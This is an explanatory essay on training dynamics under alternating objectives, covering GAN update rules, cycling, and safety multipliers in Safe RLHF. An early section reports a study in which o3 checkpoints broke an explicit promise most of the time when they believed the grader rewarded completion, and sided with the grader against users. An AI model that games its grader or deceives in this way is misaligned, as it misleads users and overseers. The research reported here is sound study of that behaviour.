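The essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, posted in 2026, calls this a conditional policy. It predicts such policies when the objectives conflict and the model can easily tell which one applies. If the model can't tell, the essay predicts "strategy churn", in which each phase partly overwrites the last. If the objectives share a useful structure, it predicts one general strategy that serves them all. The essay contains no experiments, and a commenter questioned whether training would produce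 conditional policies. With a single switch, one behaviour is right throughout the first phase and the other throughout the second, so training never rewards the model for learning when to use each. The example above works with one switch only because the cue is already built in. A model that had to discover the cue would need repeated switches or overlapping phases.

Another commenter had trained transformers on sets of regression problems that changed during training. Some models kept overwriting a memorised solution, while others learned a general method that worked on past and future problems. Overwriting was more likely when the problems changed more slowly, which fits the role of phase length in the first example.

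*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a language model's behaviour can depend on what it expects a grader to reward. The researchers studied checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

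The late checkpoint broke the promise in 87 per cent of trials when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and in 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it in 40 and 24 per cent of trials, respectively. The design needs the reversal because, in preliminary tests with documents about only one authority, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing, which made it impossible to tell whose preference they were following. On average over 14 evaluations, the later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users or company leadership on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

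These results show that behaviour can depend on the model's beliefs about the grader, and that this dependence grew during the run. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from one run and didn't vary the order or length of any phases, so the results don't show that alternating between objectives causes the dependence. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect.

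*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Regularly switching between objectives makes training more diverse, so it might have this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Under alternation, the pressure on a trait may reverse at every switch. To find out whether switching produces conditional behaviour, researchers could train copies of one model on the same data with short phases, long phases or everything mixed together, then compare how much each copy's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

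## Generative adversarial networks: cycling between two learners

Researchers have studied cycling between two learners most closely in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of image generators. The same mathematics can describe a language model trained against a changing judge.

A GAN consists of two networks. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the design, likens the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. If D(image) is the discriminator's output, both networks train on the quantity

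average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image)).

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity and the generator's updates lower it. At the ideal compromise, generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs 50 per cent for every image. In practice the generator often maximises the average of log D(generated image) instead. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) notes that this version has the same stationary points, and that its inventors recommended it for its stronger gradients early in training.

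Each network's loss depends partly on the other network's weights, which it cannot change. For this reason, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes GAN training as a game rather than an optimisation problem. The usual solution to a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

### One number for each network

The simplest version of the game gives each network a single number. The generator controls x and minimises the product xy, while the discriminator controls y and maximises it. For instance, x could be how much brighter the generated images are than real ones, and y how heavily the discriminator counts brightness as a sign of a fake. If the images are too bright, y rises, and a positive y pushes x down. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

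The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. With step size η, simultaneous updates are therefore

new x = x − ηy
new y = y + ηx.

The squared distance from the compromise becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. At η = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a step, so after 1,000 steps the distance itself is about 145 times as large. Geometrically, each step runs along the tangent of a circle around the compromise, and any step along a tangent ends outside the circle. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, which take the pair through about the same total angle, the distance still grows by 65 per cent.

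With alternating updates, the discriminator responds to a generator that has already moved:

new x = x − ηy
new y = y + η(new x).

This small change stops the growth. Write x′ and y′ for the new values. The generator's step gives

x² + y² − ηxy = x′² + y² + ηx′y,

and the discriminator's step then gives

x′² + y² + ηx′y = x′² + y′² − ηx′y′.

So x² + y² − ηxy has the same value after every full turn. For η below 2, the points that share a value form an ellipse around the compromise, so training stays on the ellipse and never reaches its centre. At η = 0.1, a run that starts at (1, 0) always stays at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03 from the compromise and circles it once in about 63 steps, close to 2π/η. In the brightness example, the images keep going from too bright to too dark and back.

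### The average of a circling run

The average of the alternating run does converge. Each generator step changes x by −ηy, so the changes over T steps add up to −η times the sum of the y values. Rearranging gives

average y = (first x − last x)/(ηT).

On the ellipse, the numerator never exceeds about 2, so at η = 0.1 the average of y is within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps. The same argument works for x. The formula also holds for simultaneous updates, but there the last x grows exponentially while the denominator grows only in proportion to T, so the average diverges too. Gidel and colleagues proved both results.

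*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) points out that averaging has a theoretical guarantee only when the game is convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's. Neural network losses generally violate this condition.

### Damping both learners

A penalty on each number supplies the inward pull that the xy game lacks. Let x minimise xy + μx²/2 and let y maximise xy − μy²/2, so that μ sets the strength of the penalty. Simultaneous updates become

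new x = (1 − ημ)x − ηy
new y = ηx + (1 − ημ)y,

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ημ)² + η². This is below 1 exactly when

η < 2μ/(1 + μ²).

With μ = 0.1 the step size must stay below about 0.198, and with μ = 0.01 below about 0.02. With weak damping, training is therefore stable only if the steps are small, which makes it slow. In real networks, the penalty can also move the compromise if it is centred on the wrong point. That doesn't happen here because the penalty pulls both numbers towards zero, where the compromise already lies.

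### Looking ahead

Two other methods turn the circle into an inward spiral without changing either objective. The *extragradient method* first works out where an ordinary simultaneous step would lead, which is (x − ηy, y + ηx). It then goes back and takes the real step from (x, y), using the gradients at that trial point:

new x = x − η(y + ηx)
new y = y + η(x − ηy).

Compared with the ordinary step, x changes by an extra −η²x and y by an extra −η²y, and these extra changes point straight towards the compromise. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the compromise by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the distance shrinks as long as η is below 1.

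The extragradient method computes two gradients per learner for every update. An *optimistic update* needs only one, because it predicts the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient has just risen by some amount, the prediction assumes that it will rise by the same amount again:

new x = x − η(2y − previous y)
new y = y + η(2x − previous x).

Gidel and colleagues derived the same rule from the extragradient method by reusing the previous trial gradient, and called it "extrapolation from the past".

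The table shows (x, y) for η = 0.5, which is large enough for the paths to separate quickly. The optimistic run has no earlier gradient at its first step, so it takes an ordinary gradient step.

| Step | Simultaneous | Alternating | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.50) | (1.00, 0.50) |
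| 2 | (0.75, 1.00) | (0.75, 0.88) | (0.31, 0.75) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | (0.31, 1.03) | (−0.14, 0.72) | (−0.25, 1.00) |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.50) | (−0.20, 0.93) | (−0.46, 0.47) | (−0.75, 0.50) |
| 5 | (−1.19, 1.28) | (−0.67, 0.60) | (−0.58, 0.12) | (−0.75, −0.13) |
| 6 | (−1.83, 0.69) | (−0.97, 0.11) | (−0.50, −0.20) | (−0.38, −0.50) |
| Distance after 6 steps | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
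| Distance after 20 steps | 9.31 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The optimistic run moves outwards at first, because it has little information on which to base its prediction, and then approaches the equilibrium fastest. At η = 0.1 the two methods perform about equally well, and after 1,000 steps each has less than 1 per cent of the starting distance left.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the last iterate of optimistic training ends up close to the solution in games of this product form, with any number of variables. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened the result to exponential convergence at a fixed step size. Both results assume exact gradients, but real training estimates gradients from small random batches. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) reports that this noise undermines the convergence of both lookahead methods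 even in the product game, unless the developer reduces the noise or adjusts the step sizes. Later methods for language models use optimistic updates to enforce safety limits and extragradient steps to learn from preferences.

### What alternation guarantees in larger games

When each learner has many weights, the product xy becomes xᵀAy, where the matrix A records how strongly each of one learner's weights interacts with each of the other's. The results of Gidel and colleagues extend to this *bilinear* game if the gradients are exact and the weights can take any value. Simultaneous updates still diverge, and alternating updates with small enough steps still stay bounded without converging.

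*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains why under the same assumptions. It gives the general form of the conserved quantity and shows that an alternating turn also preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points may change shape but keeps its size. Because the system is also bounded, almost every run comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The runs need not repeat exactly. A bilinear game with equal step sizes splits into separate xy games, each with its own period, and a score that depends on several of them can look irregular even though the system is cycling.

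Their theorem allows step sizes up to 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the xy game this limit is 2, and x and y can diverge at η = 2 itself because the conserved quantity becomes (x − y)², which can stay constant while both grow without bound. From (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 2), then (−3, −4), then (5, 6).

Bailey and colleagues also bounded each learner's *regret*, which is how much higher its total payoff would have been if it had played one fixed strategy throughout. With alternating gradient steps, the regret against any fixed strategy stays below a constant, however long training lasts and however the opponent behaves. The learners still cycle, but over a long run each does nearly as well on average as it would have with any fixed strategy.

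*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which each popular method converges, again for unrestricted weights and exact gradients. For optimistic updates, every setting that converges with simultaneous steps also converges with alternating steps, and some settings converge only with alternating steps. On the xy game, these conditions allow the optimistic rule above any step size below about 0.58 with simultaneous steps and about 0.67 with alternating steps.

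Common optimisers use momentum, but no amount of it makes training converge on a bilinear game when the two learners update simultaneously. When they take turns updating, momentum can work only if at least one learner has a negative coefficient instead of the usual positive one, meaning that it subtracts part of its previous movement.

Bilinear games have no damping. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which both learners' losses curve, as in the penalised xy game. Near the solution, simultaneous updates need a number of steps proportional to κ² in the worst case, and alternating updates need a number proportional to κ, where κ is the largest curvature or interaction strength divided by the smallest curvature.

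In the penalised game, κ is 1/μ. With μ = 0.1, simultaneous updates at their best step size take about 460 steps to cut the distance to a tenth, and alternating updates at η = 0.5 take about 45. With μ = 0.01, the figures are about 46,000 and 460. Alternating updates therefore help more when the damping is weaker. The guarantee for alternating updates is local, but Zhang and colleagues also used a computer search to certify the same rate from any starting point for games whose learners interact only through a term xᵀAy.

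In many games the players choose probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved the first advantage of alternating gradient steps under such constraints. They measured the *duality gap*, the total that both players could gain by switching to their best replies. The gap of the average strategies after T steps is at most

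(9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT),

provided that the game has an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability, and that η is no larger than the smallest of those probabilities divided by ‖A‖. Simultaneous updates are known to achieve only a rate of 1/√T. If no such equilibrium exists, the 1/T result still holds for runs that start close enough to an equilibrium.

The theorem does not cover the last iterate. In the paper's example, rock-paper-scissors, the strategies first hit the boundary of the allowed region, and each contact brings them closer to the equilibrium. Once the orbit is small enough to miss the boundary, it stops shrinking and the players cycle indefinitely. The average improves steadily throughout.

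### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circle in a complete, if tiny, GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0, and the generator always outputs a single number θ. The discriminator has one weight ψ, and its log-odds that a number z is fake are ψz. Up to a constant, the shared loss is

−log(1 + e^(−ψθ)),

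which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. Near the compromise θ = ψ = 0, its slope with respect to the product ψθ is 1/2, so this *Dirac-GAN* is the xy game at half strength. Simultaneous updates move away from the compromise at every step size, and in the experiments alternating updates circled it steadily.

The discriminator's slope ψ is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots, like the policy in the earlier example with a judge. Even a generator that starts exactly on the real data moves away if ψ is not zero. While θ is 0, the discriminator classifies equally badly whatever its slope, so no gradient pushes ψ back to zero.

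Something similar can happen with photographs. If real images occupy only a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels, the discriminator's output can change steeply in directions that leave the slice without making its own loss worse, and that slope pushes the generator off the slice. Earlier work had shown that GAN training converges when it starts near the solution, provided the data vary in every direction and some further assumptions hold.

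Adding random noise to both real and generated data fixes the Dirac-GAN, because a discriminator with a steep slope then makes mistakes on noisy examples near 0. A penalty γψ²/2 on the discriminator's slope has a similar effect. With very small steps, the behaviour depends on the numbers

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

For γ between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues are complex with negative real parts, so the pair spirals inwards. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. Above 1 the pair still settles, but more slowly as γ increases, because one eigenvalue moves back towards zero. Damping the discriminator alone is enough, because the generator's error feeds into the discriminator's slope, which the penalty shrinks.

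Mescheder and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind also makes training converge near the solution in larger GANs, if the learning rate is small, the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and some regularity conditions hold. They then trained networks on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on faces at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Training was stable with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images, but without it the generators soon collapsed to a narrow range of images. This is good evidence that damping helps large GANs, but weaker evidence that those GANs converged, since the paper acknowledges that no available measure can reliably detect non-convergence in high dimensions.

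Some well-known remedies failed on the Dirac-GAN. Wasserstein GANs, which use a different loss and limit how steep the discriminator can be, kept moving around the compromise when the discriminator took a fixed number of steps per generator step. WGAN-GP, a variant with a gradient penalty, also failed because its penalty favours a slope of a fixed non-zero size. Developers have still used WGAN-GP successfully on real images, so a method that fails on the Dirac-GAN can still be useful.

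### Learning at two speeds

Another remedy lets the discriminator learn faster than the generator. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can reach its best response to the current generator before that response goes out of date. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) used a 1997 theorem to prove that such training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. When the speeds are equal, they write, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution.

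The theorem assumes that both learning rates shrink towards zero and that the generator's shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the discriminator's also goes to zero. It also assumes that all weights stay bounded and that the gradients change smoothly, which rules out networks built from the common ReLU unit. Most importantly, the discriminator must settle on a definite best response for each fixed generator, and the generator must settle when the discriminator always gives that response.

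The xy game violates this last assumption because the discriminator has no best response when x is positive, since it can always gain by raising y. Using unequal but fixed learning rates a and b doesn't help either. Each simultaneous update multiplies a suitably rescaled squared distance from the origin by 1 + ab, so the growth depends only on the product of the rates. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that using two learning rates did not help the Dirac-GAN converge, and attributed this to the lack of a best response.

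With a penalty on y, the discriminator y maximises xy − y²/2 while the generator x minimises it. For a fixed x, the discriminator's best response is y = x. Against that response the generator's gradient is x, so a slow generator moves downhill to 0. If both learners update simultaneously with steps of 0.2, the pair spirals inwards, and its distance from the origin falls to about 92 per cent of its previous value per step. With steps of 0.1 for the generator and 0.4 for the discriminator, the rotation vanishes and the distance falls to about 80 per cent per step in the long run. Using different speeds helps here because the penalty damps the fast learner.

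In experiments on several image datasets and one text dataset, Heusel and colleagues got better results with separate learning rates than with conventional training. To evaluate the images, they introduced the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. The experiments didn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. They looked for pairs of learning rates at which the generator disturbed the discriminator little, and noted that the generator's rate could even be higher, because the same step size can disturb the two networks by different amounts.

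### Rotation in trained networks

All these explanations depend on real GANs rotating, and until 2019 the evidence for that came mainly from small games. Berard and colleagues applied their eigenvalue and path-angle tests to GANs trained on points from two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used two GAN losses, and in every case the path angle had the bump that marks rotation and the eigenvalues had large imaginary parts. In most cases the networks were also close to a stable point, so rotation and inward pull were present together, as in the damped xy game.

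The stable points were not Nash equilibria, because the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, where some change to its weights would have lowered the loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. A small game shows how such a point can be stable. Let x minimise xy − 0.1x² and let y maximise xy − 0.25y². With y fixed at 0, x would move away from 0, because −0.1x² falls in both directions. But as x grows, y grows too and pushes x back. Simultaneous updates at η = 0.1 shrink the distance from (0, 0) by about 1 per cent a step. The GANs in the study produced good images at points like this, so a developer who required a Nash equilibrium might reject a usable model.

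Alternation also helps when training real GANs. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that alternating updates reached a given image quality in fewer steps than simultaneous ones, both with plain gradient steps and with an Adam-like optimiser. With plain steps, the final quality was also better. Optimistic updates helped only when the learners updated simultaneously, perhaps because alternation already removes much of the problem that optimistic updates address. Gidel and colleagues had earlier reported that methods that included extrapolation and averaging improved two image-quality scores by 4 to 6 per cent.

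The exact results are much less likely to carry over. The conserved quantity and the 63-step circle depend on the product form of the game, and any curvature in the losses breaks them. The proofs that averages or last iterates converge rest on conditions that large networks don't meet. The GANs were also far smaller than current language models.

Curvature can even create a cycle that the lookahead methods can't escape. Suppose x minimises and y maximises

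xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The only stationary point is still (0, 0). Near it, the y² term pushes the pair outwards, while far away the y⁴ term pulls it back in. With very small steps, every run that doesn't start at (0, 0) ends up on the same loop, where x and y each swing between about −1.15 and 1.15.

Hsieh and colleagues proved that such loops attract a wide range of methods, including extragradient and optimistic methods, alternating versions, and those in which one learner takes several steps per turn. The proof assumes that the step size shrinks towards zero, so that all the methods eventually follow the same smooth path. In the example, the extragradient method's inward pull is about η²/2 per step and the outward push near the centre is about 0.05η, so the pull is stronger only while η is above roughly 0.1. A method can therefore converge in the xy game and still cycle forever in a slightly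 different game. Hsieh and colleagues also describe games in which a good solution is stable but surrounded by an unstable loop. In these games, runs with noisy gradients are likely to end up away from the solution.

Their examples have only two variables, and it is unclear how often large networks contain such loops. Berard and colleagues took the best-performing model of each run as the end point, so their measurements can't settle the question. They show that training passed close to a stable point, but not that it would have stayed there.

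## Helpfulness under a safety limit with an adjustable weight

A developer can set a limit on unsafe behaviour and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it, instead of giving safety its own training phase. The training algorithm then adjusts how heavily unsafe responses count, much as staff might reweight the rewards by hand between releases. This weight, called a *multiplier*, is a second learner that reacts to the model, like the discriminator in a GAN, but is only a single number.

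### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a language model. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A *cost model* learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to give more harmful responses higher scores.

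The labels matter because a limit needs scores with a fixed zero, and comparisons alone don't provide one. The cost model's training therefore pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Ideally every response would score below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit.

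An average can hide a few bad cases. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average to zero.

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, combines the two goals into one quantity:

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit).

Training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity and the multiplier λ to lower it, so λ goes up when the average cost is over the limit and down when it is under. The method divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge steps. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 3, cost has three quarters of the weight.

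Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, they tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one. But if training converges, a fixed weight equal to the adjustable weight's final value should in principle lead to the same policy. The adjustable weight may therefore have done better because it reached a suitable value that the seven widely spaced weights missed.

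The paper reports these multiplier settings for the three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier's step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The paper plots the multiplier and a moving average of the cost for the first round, and says the multiplier is smaller once the model meets the limit. It says the third round mostly maintained the model's safety because the model was already safe enough. Neither observation shows a repeating cycle. The rounds also can't be treated as successive swings, because each began with a reset multiplier and newly trained reward and cost models.

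### One swing, turn by turn

A problem with only two possible responses shows how a cycle could arise. It comes from Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Call the responses a full answer and a refusal. The full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for safety, and the refusal scores 0 and 0.3. The average safety score must not be negative. If p is the probability of a full answer, that average is

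−0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 − p,

so the limit is p ≤ 0.3. The reference model also gives the full answer a probability of 0.3, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.05. The best policy is the reference model itself, and the matching multiplier is 1, because at λ = 1 the penalty on a full answer exactly cancels its advantage in helpfulness.

Let a be the policy's deviation from the reference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With both step sizes at 0.6, as in the paper, one turn is

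new a = 0.97a − 0.6(λ − 1)
new λ = λ + 0.6(p − 0.3), or zero if that is negative.

The first line is a *natural gradient* step, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the response probabilities. The 0.97 comes from the KL penalty, which removes 3 per cent of the deviation each turn.

The table applies these rules starting from p = 0.3 and λ = 0. Neither the table nor the stability calculation after it comes from the paper. The multiplier update uses the policy's new p when updates alternate and its old p when they are simultaneous.

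| Turn | p, alternating | λ, alternating | p, simultaneous | λ, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.86 | 0.50 | 2.19 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 1.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

In the alternating run, unsafe answers carry no penalty at first, so the policy gives more of them. Each turn over the limit raises the multiplier, but it takes five turns to get close to 1, and by then p is 0.75. The policy then starts to refuse more often. It gets back to the limit around turn 11, but the multiplier is still above 1.8, so refusals keep rising and reach about 95 per cent by turn 18. The multiplier falls while the policy is under the limit. When the policy returns to the limit at turn 25, the multiplier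 is only 0.30, and unsafe answers start to increase again.

The multiplier lags behind the violations because it adds up past ones. It rises fastest when violations are at their worst and peaks about a quarter of a cycle later, after they have stopped.

### When the swings shrink

The second peak in the alternating run is lower than the first, at 0.62 instead of 0.75. In the simultaneous run, p keeps returning to about 0.82. An eigenvalue calculation explains the difference.

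Near the solution, p − 0.3 is approximately 0.21a, because the slope of p against its log-odds is p(1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.7. With simultaneous updates, one turn therefore multiplies the deviations in a and λ by the matrix with rows

(0.97, −0.6) and (0.126, 1).

Its eigenvalues are complex, and their squared magnitude is the determinant, 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.126 ≈ 1.046. Their magnitude is therefore about 1.02, so small swings grow by about 2 per cent a turn. The swings stop growing once they are large enough for the multiplier to reach zero each time, since it can't go any lower. From then on, the policy's share of full answers cycles between almost zero and about 82 per cent.

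If the multiplier updates after the policy, the second row becomes (0.122, 0.924). The determinant falls to 0.97 and the size of the eigenvalues to 0.985. The swings now shrink slowly, with about 71 per cent of the deviation left after a full cycle of about 23 turns.

For a policy step η and a multiplier step s, the determinant with simultaneous updates is

1 − ηβ + 0.21ηs.

It is below 1 exactly when

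0.21s < β.

For ordinary policy steps, this is the condition for small swings to die out. It doesn't depend on the size of the policy step, which scales the damping and the rotation equally. At β = 0.05 the multiplier's step must be below about 0.24, so a step of 0.6 is too large. With alternating updates, the determinant is 1 − ηβ whatever the multiplier's step, and small swings shrink as long as that step is below about 31.

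Li and colleagues report that the standard method kept oscillating on this problem instead of converging. They give the step sizes for the run but not the order of the updates. When they describe such methods in general, the multiplier is updated after the policy, but when they illustrate why the standard method fails, the two are updated simultaneously. The reported failure fits simultaneous updates much better, since alternating updates would have settled.

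*Safe RLHF* describes its updates as alternating, but its formulas are also simultaneous in this sense, because they compute both updates from the old policy and the old multiplier. The method also estimates the cost with a moving average, which adds a delay regardless of the order of the updates.

With many possible responses, the 0.21 becomes the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1. With a multiplier near 1 and a step of 0.04, the condition holds if the standard deviation of the cost is below about 1.6 points. For the first round's step of 0.01, the threshold is about 3.2 points. A limit of −3 suggests that costs vary by several points, so their runs may or may not have met the condition. This estimate is rough because their policy updates were not natural gradient steps. They also trained on example answers throughout,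 which probably added damping.

### A multiplier that changes at different speeds

*Safe RLHF* updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

new log λ = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit).

For small steps, λ changes by about αλ² times the excess cost. At the same excess cost, a multiplier of 2 therefore changes four times as fast as a multiplier of 1, and a multiplier of 0.1 changes one hundredth as fast.

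Suppose α = 0.04 and the average cost stays 1 point above the limit. Starting from 1, the multiplier doubles in about 13 updates and passes 100 by the 27th. Starting from 0.01, it needs about 2,500 updates to reach 1. If a policy can't meet the limit quickly, the multiplier may therefore grow so large that training nearly ignores helpfulness. A cap on the multiplier prevents this. After a long safe period, the multiplier can also be so low that it responds to new violations only after a long delay, which a cap doesn't prevent.

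### Optimistic updates for the policy and the multiplier

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic method, which is based on the same kind of lookahead as optimistic updates for GANs. It keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and the multiplier. Each turn has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by updating the actual policy with the last predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier by updating the actual multiplier with the last predicted policy.
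3. Update the actual policy with the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier with the new predicted policy.

Both policy steps start from the same actual policy, and their gradients differ only in the weight on safety. The predicted policy has to generate responses for scoring, but the method never needs a gradient at that policy.

This method converged to the solution in the paper's run of the two-response problem, which is consistent with the eigenvalue calculation. Its largest eigenvalues have size 0.94, compared with 0.985 for ordinary alternating updates, so it needs about a quarter as many turns, although each turn updates the policy twice.

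The main theorem says that the last iterate converges geometrically. The squared error of the multiplier plus the KL divergence between the best policy and the current one is at most a constant times ρ^(t−1) after t turns, for some ρ below 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- All reward scores lie between −R and R for some number R.
- The reference model gives every allowed response at least some fixed positive probability.

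It also assumes that each update finds the exact best response probabilities. With one limit and the paper's suggested step sizes, ρ is at least 3R/(3R + β). For R = 10 and β = 0.1, that is about 0.997, so the bound takes at least 200 turns to halve, though actual convergence may be much faster.

A second result covers policies with adjustable weights, such as neural networks, and allows for errors in each update. It guarantees convergence only to a region around the solution, and that region grows as the smallest probability of any allowed response shrinks. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and many allowed responses are far less likely than that. The region is then so large that the guarantee places no practical limit on a language model's behaviour. The proof also assumes that the set of policies the network can represent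 is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks.

The paper motivates the method with the failure of simultaneous updates in a bilinear game. That game has no damping because it leaves out the KL penalty. In the two-response problem, which includes the penalty, even simultaneous updates converge if the multiplier's step is small enough. The standard method can therefore converge in some cases, even though it has no general guarantee.

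### The experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B, using about 27,000 training prompts and the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They chose a learning rate and a step size that would make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, about five times the one in *Safe RLHF*. The step size for the logarithm of the multiplier was 0.5, between 12 and 50 times as large as in *Safe RLHF*.

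The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept competitive rewards, while the standard version ended up less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version also scored higher for both helpfulness and safety. This is good evidence that the optimistic version tolerates large steps, but it doesn't show that the standard version cycles at ordinary settings. The scores came from learned reward and safety models, so the test could easily miss a policy that exploited their errors.

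The experiment also used a simpler algorithm than the theory. The policy followed a standard reinforcement-learning update, and only the multiplier's update was optimistic. If g is the latest excess cost, the logarithm of the multiplier changed in proportion to

2 × current g − previous g.

In the two-response problem, applying the same change only to the multiplier reduces the eigenvalue magnitude for simultaneous updates from 1.02 to 0.99. The swings then shrink, but far more slowly than with the full method.

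Over a run, these changes add up to the sum of all values of g so far, with the latest value counted twice. The optimistic multiplier therefore responds to current violations as well as accumulated ones. Engineers already used this idea in control systems, and an earlier group had applied it to multipliers.

### Controlling the multiplier like a thermostat

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier as a controller. The ordinary update is *integral control*, since it accumulates past errors. They added a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to increases in cost:

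λ = K_P × excess cost + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost,

with negative values set to zero. Control engineers call this combination PID control.

The proportional term damps the swings because it falls as soon as violations fall, while the integral term is still near its peak. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still necessary because without it the multiplier would drop to zero at the limit, and the policy would start to exceed the limit again.

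Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks that require reaching goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. In one task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations, and the robot still earned good rewards.

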